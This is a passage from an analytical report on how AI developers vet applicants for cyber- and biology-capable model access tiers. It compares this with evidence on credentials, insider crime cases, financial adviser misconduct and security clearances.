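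Anthropic's target response times suggest where it concentrates its effort. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days and placed applicants in the highest tier they qualified for. By December, applicants chose a tier themselves, and the target for Defense Access had fallen to two days. Two days is long enough to confirm an identity and read a description, but probably not to investigate the applicant. Red Team reviews have a target of two weeks and are running late because of high demand. Specialized Access takes longer because the US government takes part in each review.

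An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or the organisation has stronger evidence. The published evidence list helps applicants see what they lacked. For example, a small firm that had one certified tester can see that it needs two.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for refusing access have little to do with documents. In October, Anthropic listed five considerations, but it had removed the list from the page by December. They included the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic could verify the organisation, and the tier the applicant wanted. Anthropic also considered the legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It could therefore refuse an honest firm with certified staff because of the country where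 the firm operates.

The fifth was who would ultimately benefit from the work. Anthropic said it was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Yet it now publishes an evidence list for government red teams. These positions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to help a ministry test its own network but hesitates to help a contractor build tools for an intelligence agency.

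OpenAI tells refused applicants much less. They can retry the identity check only if the system offers another attempt. If that fails, OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or "provide details about the checks behind the result". The company explains some problems, such as a missing security key, and lets people reapply after fixing them. It also invited some Blue users to reapply after a fault in its verification process led it to remove their access.

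There is a good argument for keeping some of this secret. If OpenAI told a forger that an address didn't match a credit record, the forger would correct the address. But the argument applies only to fraud checks, not to the kinds of evidence that count in an applicant's favour. Anthropic tells everyone that it will accept an OSCP certificate, and this hardly helps an impostor, who still has to pass the exam or find an accomplice who has. OpenAI could also publish the kinds of evidence it accepts and keep its fraud checks private.

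### Three invented applicants

A freelance bug hunter with public credit for finding dozens of serious flaws, but no certificates, can apply to Anthropic by verifying as an individual and describing the work. The hunter would probably get Defense Access within days. Independent bug bounty research counts as internal use if the hunter follows the bounty programme's rules and isn't working for a client. Anthropic doesn't require a public record, though links to one may help a reviewer.

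Only organisations can get Red Team Access, so the hunter wouldn't qualify even with an excellent record and a pass in the OSCP exam. Defense Access still blocked nearly all the attack tasks in Anthropic's own test, so the hunter could confirm that a flaw is real but might not get help turning it into a working attack.

The hunter could, however, found a company. If the next CVE credit named the company, it would have the only evidence Anthropic asks of a testing firm, and Anthropic states no minimum company age or staff size for this route. The company would need an Enterprise or API account and would have to attest to stricter security, including background checks. A founder with no staff would be attesting to their own background check. Founding the company would not change the hunter's skill or honesty, and Anthropic could still reject the application.

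To be considered for OpenAI's Blue tier, the hunter needs a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. A strong record might count as evidence that the hunter strengthens cybersecurity generally, but OpenAI's published steps for individuals don't include a place to submit it. Individuals can't apply for the Red tier. Blue may not help much with exploits, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced test requests at that tier.

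Another example is a two-person testing firm that registered 14 months ago. It has one tester with an OSCP certificate, a website and a reference from a recent client, but no CVE credit, accreditation or FIRST membership. It meets Anthropic's age requirement by two months but doesn't qualify for Red Team Access because it needs two certified testers. It would probably get Defense Access. To get Red Team Access, the firm could have its second tester earn a certificate, or it could find a flaw and get a CVE credit in its own name. A credit that either founder earned personally before starting the firm wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic requires the proof to be in the firm's name.

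Even with Red Team Access, the firm would need approval as a managed service before it could use Claude for its clients. This takes about another week, and the firm would have to name a company officer who signs off. In a firm this small, the officer is probably one of the testers.

At OpenAI, the firm fills in the form for organisations. OpenAI publishes no minimum age, size or number of certificates, so outsiders cannot predict whether the firm would be approved, or whether it would do better there than at Anthropic. The firm should also ask how the rules apply to client work. OpenAI allows tests on other people's systems with explicit permission, but it also describes Daybreak as for "approved internal use only". A tester who uses the model during an authorised test and then gives the client a report seems to satisfy the first rule but might break the second.

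The last applicant is a bank with a 20-person red team. No one on the team holds a certificate, but the team has a redacted report of a recent internal test. When applying to Anthropic, the bank can use its annual report as proof of a security programme. The bank also names the team and its leader, confirms that a manager approves each test, and submits the redacted test report as proof of skill. If the bank counts as critical infrastructure, it adds its registry listing. It then meets every published evidence requirement for Red Team Access without a certificate.

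The report is the weakest of the three proofs of skill that Anthropic accepts from such a team, because the bank wrote it itself and removing the sensitive parts makes it harder to check. A reviewer can confirm a certificate with its issuer, but has to judge a report by whether it reads like competent work, which a language model could now imitate. The bank's main advantage is that its identity is not in doubt.

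An organisation would need Specialized Access only if Red Team Access blocked authorised tests of something like an interbank payment system. Any outside testers it relied on would have to apply for access themselves.

The bank looks like a good candidate for Red at OpenAI, because OpenAI gives priority to finance. The redacted report might help if it asked for more information. The bank would still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

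Under the published rules, the bank gets the most access despite having no certificates. The bug hunter may have the best record but gets the least access. The firm's single certificate doesn't help it meet Anthropic's requirements. When admitting users, both programmes give much more weight to whether an applicant is an organisation or an individual than to whether they have certificates. This can be reasonable, because a bank can supervise and discipline its testers, while a freelancer has no supervisor. But it makes the programmes' records a poor guide to the value of certificates. If red-team users misused the models less than individuals did, their employers' supervision could be the reason, and their certificates might have contributed nothing.

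### Access for biologists

Both companies run separate programmes for biology, and approval for security work doesn't extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on for every tier of cyber access. Researchers who need its restricted Mythos 5.2 model for biology apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

OpenAI checks institutions more than individual biologists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they have authority to apply for it. The proposed research must fit the institution's mission. A vaccine institute, for example, could easily explain an interest in viruses. This tests purpose better than a description alone, because reviewers can compare the proposal with the institution's past work. The test is still indirect, since someone at a vaccine institute could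 be planning a harmful project. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have service agreements, OpenAI also considers the institutions' biosafety and security controls.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised family of models for life scientists, in two tiers. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research gives access to more capable models for frontier work after a further review. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that a verified member of an organisation can apply, but a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before access begins. Laboratories at American universities can apply through their principal investigator, the scientist in charge. Each laboratory needs its own approval, so a university email address isn't enough. *Introducing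 GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the models to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that safeguards for biological AI tools should depend less on inspecting content and more on verifying and monitoring users. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, so a filter that looks for dangerous content can miss a new threat. The paper proposes a three-tier system, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks, in which research institutions vouch for users. A university knows whether someone works in its laboratories and whether colleagues have complained about them, which a developer could hardly learn from a passport and a selfie.

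Institutions can also have dishonest staff, so on OpenAI's biology form an organisation attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, that it regularly reviews who has access, and that a named person is responsible for detecting insider threats. OpenAI relies on the organisation's signed statement that these controls exist.

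## What professional credentials show about security workers

The three certificates Anthropic gives as examples all test whether a person can break into computers. Certifying bodies ask much less about how candidates have behaved, and they mostly take the candidates' word for it.

### What the exams test

| Credential | What it tests | What it asks about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OSCP | Breaking into machines on a practice network, then writing a report | Identity, and honesty during the exam |
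| GPEN | Knowledge of testing methods, with some practical tasks | Agreement to a code of ethics |
| CREST Registered Tester | Finding and exploiting flaws in a practical exam | Agreement to a code of conduct |
| CISSP | Broad knowledge of security, plus five years of paid work | Questions about past crimes, an endorsement and a code of ethics |
| CREST accreditation of a firm | The firm's procedures for tests, staff and client data | The firm's own vetting of its staff, and a code of conduct |

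OffSec, the training company behind the OSCP, gives each candidate a network of unfamiliar machines. The candidate has just under 24 hours to break into enough of them, and another day to write a report explaining the method. A supervisor watches by webcam. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the holder has the skills to do a tester's work and to break into a company that hadn't hired them. Candidates don't need an employer, previous experience or a police check to take the exam.

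The GPEN and CREST exams are shorter and test similar skills. Holders agree to a code of conduct, but a dishonest person can do that as easily as an honest one. The code is more useful after certification, because the issuer can withdraw the certificate from a holder who breaks it.

CISSP, a general qualification for experienced security staff, comes closer to checking conduct. ISC2, the association that issues it, requires five years of paid work in the field, though a relevant degree can replace one of them. It also asks candidates about criminal convictions, revoked professional licences and involvement in criminal hacking. Someone who already holds an ISC2 certification must endorse the application. The endorser can confirm where a candidate has worked, but may know nothing about what the candidate does outside work. CISSP is also weaker evidence than an OSCP that someone can handle an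 exploit, because its exam tests knowledge rather than skill in attacking systems.

ISC2's code of ethics tells members to protect society, act honestly and legally, serve their employers and clients competently, and advance the profession. ISC2 enforces the code by acting on complaints, so it can expel a member only after someone has reported misconduct. The number of expulsions is therefore a poor measure of how members behave, because an association that expels nobody may have honest members or may not have caught the dishonest ones.

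When CREST accredits a firm, it assesses the firm's procedures but leaves hiring to the firm. The British CHECK scheme is stricter about individuals, because its testers need a government security clearance.

In July 2026 CREST added an optional module for firms that use AI in penetration tests. Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reported that ten firms had earned it by September. Independent assessors examine how each firm governs its use of AI, which is useful evidence of how it would handle a powerful model. But the module is too new to have a track record, and a well-governed firm can still employ someone who hides what they are doing.

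### Jobs in IT and computer crime

Research on jobs and education in IT offers indirect evidence on whether people with standing in the field commit fewer computer crimes. Criminologists have long found that people commit fewer crimes while they have a job, because they have more to lose and colleagues may notice what they do. The same reasons might make credential holders safer.

Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, doubted that this pattern would hold for computer crime. Police rarely catch hackers, and coworkers can't easily tell what someone is doing at a keyboard. A job in IT also gives people knowledge and access they could misuse, and Dutch case studies had found criminal groups approaching IT workers for help. The researchers therefore predicted that having a job, especially one in IT, would make cybercrime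 more likely.

The researchers combined Dutch police and population records from 2000 to 2012. Police had suspected 870 adults of crimes that require a computer, mostly breaking into systems, and 1,144,740 adults of other crimes. The researchers then compared each suspect with the same person in other years. For example, if someone worked in IT for six years and was unemployed for four, the researchers could see in which of those years police had suspected them of hacking. This method rules out explanations that stay the same throughout life, such as a natural talent for computers.

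The results in the table are odds ratios. A figure of 0.90 means the odds of being a suspect were 10% lower than in the comparison years, and 1.14 means they were 14% higher.

| Situation | Compared with | Cybercrime | Other crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in IT | No job | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Job outside IT | No job | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Course in IT | No course | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Course in another subject | No course | 1.10 | 0.92 |
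| Living with a partner | Living alone | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Living with a partner and child | Living alone | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Having a job or taking a course was associated with less crime of other kinds. For cybercrime, only the two household figures in the table are statistically significant. The researchers still gave some weight to the increase during IT jobs because their data covered every registered suspect rather than a sample. With only 870 suspects, that seems like too much weight. Given its standard error, the IT figure is compatible with anything from about 30% lower odds to about 80% higher. The study therefore doesn't show whether working in IT makes people more or less likely to hack.

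The study also couldn't test whether honest people are more likely to earn credentials. It compared each suspect only with themselves. This let the researchers test whether a credential restrains a holder who doesn't want to lose it, but it removed any lasting difference between honest and dishonest people. The data also exclude IT workers who never came to the attention of the police, so the 14% figure doesn't compare IT workers with everyone else.

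The police records also don't distinguish someone who guessed an acquaintance's password from someone who carried out an advanced attack. Of the 870 cybercrime suspects, 470 had also been suspects in other kinds of crime, and many of them may therefore have had little in common with a professional tester. Police miss most computer crime, and the most skilled offenders may work from other countries.

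A later study, by Weulen Kranenbarg and two colleagues in 2022, followed young people. In its summary of the study, VU Amsterdam suggests aiming prevention programmes at "relatively high risk groups, such as ICT students". This is a reason not to treat technical training as a sign of good character, but it isn't evidence against certified professionals, who are older and have careers to protect.

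### Crimes at work and elsewhere

People who commit computer crimes through their jobs seldom need much technical skill. Hutchings and Collier (2019), in *Inside out*, used a University of Cambridge database of British arrests and prosecutions, compiled from news reports and police press releases. Of the 635 cases from 2010 to 2018 that they could classify, 149 (23.5%) took place through the suspect's work.

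Of the 143 workplace cases with enough detail, 19 (13%) required technical skill, compared with 269 of 478 other cases (56%). Most workplace suspects had misused access to data. One, a council secretary, looked up a victim of child sexual abuse and passed the information to her boyfriend, who was among those accused of the abuse. Workplace suspects were also older than other suspects, averaging 37 compared with 30 or 31, and more often acted alone.

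The 19 technical cases are the most relevant to a reviewer worried about exploits. They make up only 7% of the study's technical cases, but this doesn't show that security workers rarely commit such crimes. Hutchings and Collier recorded whether a crime was connected to the suspect's work, not whether the suspect worked in security. Someone who defended networks for a living and attacked unrelated companies in their spare time would probably count as an outsider.

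The figures also depend on which employers call the police. Police officers and staff made up 51 of the 149 workplace suspects, while banks and other financial institutions accounted for 19. Police forces have established procedures for investigating and prosecuting their own staff, whereas a company may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly, so the difference doesn't mean that police officers are less honest than bankers.

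Hutchings and Collier cite a Swiss survey in which only 29.3% of the commercial sector and 9.5% of the financial sector reported employees' crimes to the police. Companies were least likely to report breaches of company secrecy, the category closest to stealing an exploit. A background check limited to convictions could therefore miss an applicant who was dismissed for such a breach.

Surveys of businesses can include some of the cases that never reach the police. In *Differentiating Insider and Outsider Cyberattacks on Businesses*, Dearden, Parti and colleagues (2023) surveyed 350 businesses in Virginia and clearly identified 17 attacks by insiders and 29 by outsiders. Insiders carried out 37% of the identified attacks, a larger share than in the British cases. The two studies cover different countries and define attacks differently, and 17 is a small number. Still, one would expect this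 difference if companies handle many insider cases privately.

Neither study can show what share of security workers commit crimes, because neither counts those who had the opportunity and stayed honest. Anonymous surveys of security workers could help, since they can reveal undetected crimes. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues recommended adding questions about cybercrime to long-running surveys, though their aim was to learn when in life people are more likely to commit it.

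A survey asking certified security testers whether they had done illegal work would have to define the term carefully, because it could cover both extortion and a quick look at a server without permission. Some offenders would lie. The researchers would also have to ask equally skilled people outside the profession the same questions. If 3% of certified testers admitted to a crime, that would be evidence in favour of certificates only if more than 3% of the comparison group did.

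### Three men who worked for ransomware victims

In 2023 three men whose jobs involved helping victims of ransomware began attacking companies with it. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, a security company. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims for DigitalMint, a Chicago company.

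According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the three men agreed to give a criminal group called BlackCat, or ALPHV, 20% of any ransom in return for the software and a platform for extorting victims. The Chicago Sun-Times' *Employee of Chicago cybersecurity firm brokered $75m in ransom payments* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, Goldberg looked for weaknesses and broke into networks, while Martin chose victims, copied their data and locked their systems.

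They attacked five American companies. One, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million, which the men split after BlackCat took its share. The other four did not pay. The attackers also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

Martino's second scheme did far more financial damage. DigitalMint assigned him to negotiate for five clients that BlackCat had attacked, and he secretly told the gang each client's insurance limits and how much it was prepared to pay. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* put the total ransoms at $75.3 million, including almost $26.8 million from a nonprofit.

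In one negotiation, Martino offered the gang $1 million and pleaded that the client, a hospitality company, was losing money. His employer and the client could read those messages, but in a separate channel he had told the gang to keep refusing until he found out the most the client would pay. The client eventually paid nearly $16.5 million.

All three pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each in the spring of 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July.

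Goldberg, Sygnia's director of incident response, had a record that would have impressed a reviewer. *Ryan Goldberg*, a profile on the website of the security training organisation SANS, lists more than 15 years of experience and five certificates, including two in digital forensics from the US Department of Defense. It also lists earlier jobs at firms such as EY and Booz Allen Hamilton. The profile doesn't mention the criminal case, but the name, employer and field of work match the defendant's. These credentials would have confirmed that Goldberg could investigate an attack, but they could not have revealed the debts that he later told the FBI had led him into the scheme.

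Martino also had a long career in security, going back to at least 2015, including jobs at Booz Allen Hamilton and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. DigitalMint says it ran background checks and had other industry-standard controls. But CyberScoop reported from court records that Martino was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. The two schemes behind his conviction began in April 2023.

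Martin's job would have been especially misleading as evidence of honesty. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* says that DigitalMint hired Martin as Martino's coworker after the conspiracy had begun. Martin had deceived DigitalMint too, but a reviewer who confirmed that he worked there might have assumed that the company had established his honesty. A colleague's reference might have been no more reliable, since the colleague could have been Martino.

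The employer's supervision also failed. CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks* reported that DigitalMint suspended Martino's access after the Justice Department told the company about its investigation in April 2025. That was two years after Martino started betraying clients. According to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*, DigitalMint now requires negotiators to work on platforms that keep a log, and one of its founders oversees every negotiation.

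Goldberg, Martin and Martino could each plausibly have qualified under the December 2026 rules for Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers incident response and doesn't require a certificate. It is less clear how much a model would have helped them, since BlackCat already supplied the ransomware and Martino needed no hacking skill to pass on his clients' secrets. The case is better evidence about the honesty of people in trusted jobs than about how they would use an AI model.

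### The executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams stole the kind of tool that access programmes try to control. He was an executive at Trenchant, a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and writes exploits for the US government and its allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government.

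*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) traces Williams's career from Australia's signals intelligence agency, where he worked from about 2007, to a company that later became part of Trenchant. At the agency, he helped assess whether products were secure enough for classified networks. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* adds that he had served in the Australian air force reserves and earned more than $775,000 at Trenchant in 2024.

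Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022, using a false name and an encrypted email service. He signed a contract for each tool, with further payments if he kept the tool working after the maker of the targeted software released a patch. The contracts were worth about $4 million in total, of which he received about $1.3 million. Trenchant kept its tools on a network not connected to the internet, but Williams had access to everything on it, including the logs. He copied the tools onto a portable device.

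In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company put Williams in charge of its investigation. Early in 2025, he suspended a developer, whom the company then fired. The developer told reporters that he had never had access to the tools he was suspected of leaking. Williams made another sale that June, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He explained to them how an insider could copy code from the network, and later admitted that he had used that method himself. The agents confronted him with their evidence in August, and he confessed. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

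Williams told the court that he had been suffering from depression, burnout and money problems. Prosecutors blamed his taste for luxury and said he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts. He stole the tools about 15 years after starting his career in intelligence. A background check when he was hired could not have revealed what he would do years later.

A reviewer would have found almost no reason to doubt Williams. He had worked for an intelligence agency and ran a firm with government customers. Insurance Journal's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) reported that the Justice Department called his employer a "cleared defense contractor", meaning the government had approved it to handle classified work. Uren expected such a contractor to have fairly strict security already, and predicted that governments would push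 for better staff checks.

Anthropic might have hesitated over an application from Trenchant because of how the firm's intelligence customers might use the model, but not because of Williams. As general manager, he could have signed the firm's attestations himself, named the users and taken charge of any inquiry into misuse, as he did when the exploits were stolen. A dishonest senior manager is therefore especially hard to catch when a developer relies on an organisation to supervise its own staff.

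Williams and Martino also had a lot to lose. Both had well-established careers, and each was married with two young children. In the Dutch study, living with a partner and child was associated with the largest drop in cybercrime. That average, taken across hundreds of people, may well be right, but a reviewer can't use it to predict what one applicant will do.

### Why the cases give no rate

These four convictions show that people with strong credentials sometimes commit serious computer crimes, but not whether they do so more or less often than others with the same skills. Finding out would require dividing the number of offenders in each group by the group's size. Suppose there are 1,000 certified testers, two of whom commit crimes, and 100 uncertified testers, one of whom does. The certified group would produce twice as many court cases, even though its members were one-fifth as likely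 to offend.

News reports can't supply these numbers, because journalists and prosecutors don't choose cases at random. A ransomware negotiator who secretly works for the gang is more newsworthy than a teenager who guesses a password. Skilled insiders can also do more damage, which attracts more attention from investigators, and they have careers that reporters can describe. Many ransomware attackers are never identified, so nobody knows whether they hold certificates.

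But news reports also miss some skilled insiders, who know how companies detect theft and may have the access to hide it, as Williams did. Their employers may also prefer a quiet dismissal to a public trial. CyberScoop called the Martino case an "extreme, albeit rare" example of what can go wrong in ransom negotiation. It is reasonable to guess that such cases are rare, but the known ones can't confirm it, because Martino's own employer would have said the same about its negotiators before the Justice Department contacted it.

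Known exploit sales can easily mislead reviewers about which security workers are risky. Zetter Zero Day notes that earlier sales by people who made hacking tools for Western governments had generally involved independent researchers selling their own work, often to countries friendly with the United States. A reviewer who knew only those cases might have judged independents the main risk and defence contractors' executives safe, then reversed that judgment after the Williams case. Neither judgment would be sound without knowing how many independent researchers and contractors' employees had the chance to sell an exploit and didn't.

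## How vetting has performed in other professions

For American financial advisers, unlike security workers, there are counts of both the offenders and the people who had the chance to offend. The records on spies and on scientists who handle dangerous pathogens are less complete, but they also cover people who passed a check before anyone trusted them.

### Financial advisers with a past

Brokers in the United States must pass exams and register with FINRA, an industry body that Congress has authorised to protect investors. FINRA publishes their jobs, qualifications, customer disputes and punishments in a database called BrokerCheck.

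In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2016), Egan, Matvos and Seru followed about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Customers sometimes complain without good reason, so the researchers counted only six of the 23 types of entry in FINRA's records as misconduct. These included regulators' penalties, criminal cases that went against the adviser, and disputes that ended with a settlement or award to the customer. About 7% of advisers had at least one such entry, and 0.6% received a new one in any given year. The median settlement was $40,000, which suggests that most cases weren't clerical slips.

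Advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. This held when the researchers compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so differences in firms' clients or products don't fully explain it. The risk faded slowly. In the first year after an offence, 11% of offenders received another entry on their record. In the ninth year 1.5% did, which was still more than double the average.

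If misconduct among financial advisers were random, about 2% of offenders would have had a second entry on their records. The actual figure was 27%, though the paper's abstract puts it at roughly a third. Doctors face malpractice cases about as often as advisers commit misconduct, but the cases are spread over more than half of all doctors, so a past case is much weaker evidence about any one of them. Nobody knows yet whether misuse of AI models is concentrated among repeat offenders or spread widely across users.

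Even for advisers, a clean record is a weak guarantee. If the 7% of advisers with misconduct records offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly a third of new misconduct. A regulator that expelled them all would still face the other two-thirds, committed by advisers with clean records.

Qualifications were not consistently linked to lower misconduct. Advisers who had passed one of the two exams for investment advisers were about 50% more likely than average to receive a misconduct entry. The most likely reason is that they do more advising and so have more customers who can complain. Each additional qualification was associated with a risk about 5% lower, but the coefficient printed beside the 5% figure implies a fall of nearly half, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Egan and colleagues suggest that people with more qualifications may have more to lose, which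 is also the main argument for trusting certified security testers.

Employers punished advisers for misconduct, but other firms partly undid the punishment by hiring them. In the year after an offence, 48% of offenders left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of the offenders who left, 44% found another job in the industry within the year. They tended to join firms that already employed more people with records of misconduct, and those firms were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence.

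As a result, a job at some firms was much weaker evidence of a clean record than a job at others. About one adviser in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors had a record of misconduct, against almost one in five at Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer responded to the study by pointing to new managers and spending on compliance. Misconduct was also about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of it. A reviewer deciding who gets access to an AI model would likewise be wrong to treat jobs at all security firms as equally good evidence.

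### The dispute over a planner's title

The Certified Financial Planner (CFP) title is voluntary for advisers, so it resembles a security certificate more closely than compulsory registration does. Writing in the trade magazine Financial Planning, Camarda (2017) describes the CFP and two similar titles as requiring serious study, an exam and a promise to follow ethical codes much stricter than the ordinary rules for brokers. Among about 27,000 Florida brokers who appeared to serve the public, Camarda reports, only 12% held one of the three titles.

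If the Certified Financial Planner (CFP) title picked out honest people, its holders should have better records than people without it. Tharp, Camarda and colleagues (2021) tested this on Florida data from 2015 and got opposite results from two comparisons. Among everyone with a FINRA licence, CFP holders had 86% higher odds of having committed misconduct while advising. Among only those who worked as financial advisers, and after adjusting for other differences, CFP holders had 16% lower odds.

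CFP holders can have a higher rate of misconduct than non-holders overall, but a lower rate than non-holders who advise clients. Suppose 100 CFP holders all advise clients, and five have misconduct records. Another 100 people advise clients without the title, and six have records. A further 200 have licences but never meet a client, and none has a record. The rate is then 5% for CFP holders and 2% for non-holders overall, but 6% for non-holders who advise clients.

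Most research can't make that correction because the standard national data don't include each person's job. Camarda and three co-authors separately reported elevated misconduct among CFP holders in the records of 625,980 advisers, but the same objection applies to that result. Both sides of the dispute have a stake in it. Tharp holds the title, while Camarda gave it up after suing the board that awards it. The Florida paper is somewhat more credible because both of them signed it.

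The best comparison here favours the credential, but only slightly. Odds 16% lower are a small difference beside the fivefold risk associated with a past offence. Tharp and colleagues also can't tell whether earning the title makes people behave better or whether more careful people choose to earn it, though this wouldn't matter to a reviewer as long as the difference was real.

A reviewer who checks a credential only with its issuer could miss more useful evidence held elsewhere. According to Financial Planning's *CFP Board tool buries thousands of advisor red flags*, a planner could have a clean record in the CFP Board's public directory and numerous complaints on BrokerCheck, a separate public register. The directory linked to the outside records only in fine print. Money Management's *US media reports question CFP Board conduct* describes a newspaper investigation that found more than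 5,000 planners in the directory had faced formal complaints from clients. A complaint doesn't prove misconduct, but an employer or customer would want to know about it. Security testing has no public register like BrokerCheck, so a reviewer who doubts an issuer's records has no comparable source to check them against.

### Spies who held clearances

The US government checks applicants for security clearances far more thoroughly than any AI company checks its users. The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, part of a 1990s review of government secrecy, describes the process. Applicants list their past homes, jobs, relatives and any crimes, and officials check these against police and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview former spouses, employers and neighbours, and repeat the investigation at least every five years.

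A 1993 study by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, found that more than 96% of the department's vetting decisions were favourable. The process also depends heavily on applicants' candour. In 81% of the cases where investigators found something incriminating, the applicant had supplied it.

PERSEREC also keeps a database, built from public sources, of Americans who have spied against their own country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. When they began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

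Many of the 62 still depended on someone's clearance. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access to secrets, and another 12 used documents or memories from when they had access themselves. Sixteen passed on only unclassified information, which can still be a crime. The share without a clearance has grown from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began after 1989.

This comparison doesn't show that clearances make people more likely to spy, because people without one can seldom reach anything worth selling. The first comparison between CFP holders and everyone else with a licence has the same flaw. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) counted 35 known spies in 1985, the peak year, when the Defense Department alone had 4.3 million people with clearances. Even if all 35 were among them, that is fewer than one in 100,000.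 The figure leaves out spies who were never caught and cases that are still secret, and nobody knows how many of the 4.3 million would have spied without screening.

Almost none of the known spies planned to spy when they applied for their jobs. Fischer's *Espionage* describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 offenders, most of them in prison. None had taken a position of trust intending to spy. Offenders may lie about this, but the Moynihan Commission reached a similar view from a wider set of cases. It named two exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already working for foreign intelligence services when the US government hired them.

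The others usually changed after years in the job. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 27% had gone through a divorce, a death in the family or some other upheaval in the months before they first tried to spy, though they caution that most people have such troubles at some time. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, fell into debt when his marriage failed. His five-yearly check was approaching, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his clearance and his job. That fear helped drive him to offer documents on stealth aircraft to the Soviets, and the FBI caught him.

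Repeat checks often missed spying that had already begun. At least six people gained or kept a clearance while they were spies. One of them, the army warrant officer James Hall, passed two reinvestigations during seven years of selling secrets, despite spending lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where the money came from. In 1990, investigators did revoke the access of David Boone, an army codebreaker who had volunteered to spy for the Soviets two years earlier, but they did so because of his debts. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998.

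Four-fifths of the 150 spies in the 2002 study had at least one problem that the clearance rules treat as a concern, such as debt, heavy drinking or drug use. But many loyal employees have the same problems, and Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that these signs can't predict espionage by themselves. Colleagues sometimes noticed several signs in one person. Michael Allen, a navy clerk in the Philippines, photocopied too much, boasted about foreign agents and spent freely. His co-workers reported him, and investigators filmed him stuffing secret papers into his clothes. By contrast, Jeffrey Carney of the air force said that people twice walked in on him photographing documents, apologised for disturbing him and left.

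Herbig and Wiskoff still think the first check is necessary, particularly for young military recruits with money troubles. They would put more of the effort into watching people who already have access, because the most damaging spies had generally held positions of trust for years.

That advice may not apply fully to AI companies. A spy seeking a clearance must get a government job and wait months, while an applicant to Anthropic's lowest tier can expect an answer in two days. People who intend harm from the start therefore probably make up a larger share of bad actors in AI programmes than of known spies, which would make a good check at entry more useful. The spy studies also can't include infiltrators whom the clearance process rejected or deterred, so they probably understate its effect.

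### Pathogen scientists after the anthrax letters

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several people in the United States. Twenty-two people became infected and five died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for many years at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the case against him.

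If the FBI was right, the attacker was the most difficult kind of insider, an expert whose job gave him both the material and the knowledge to handle it. The case led two groups to review how the government screens such people. NSABB, a board that advises the government on biosecurity, published *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, published *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009).

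"Select agents" are the germs and toxins the government regulates most strictly. Under laws Congress passed after the 2001 attacks, anyone who wants unescorted access to these agents must pass a security risk assessment. Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about crimes, drug use, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases.

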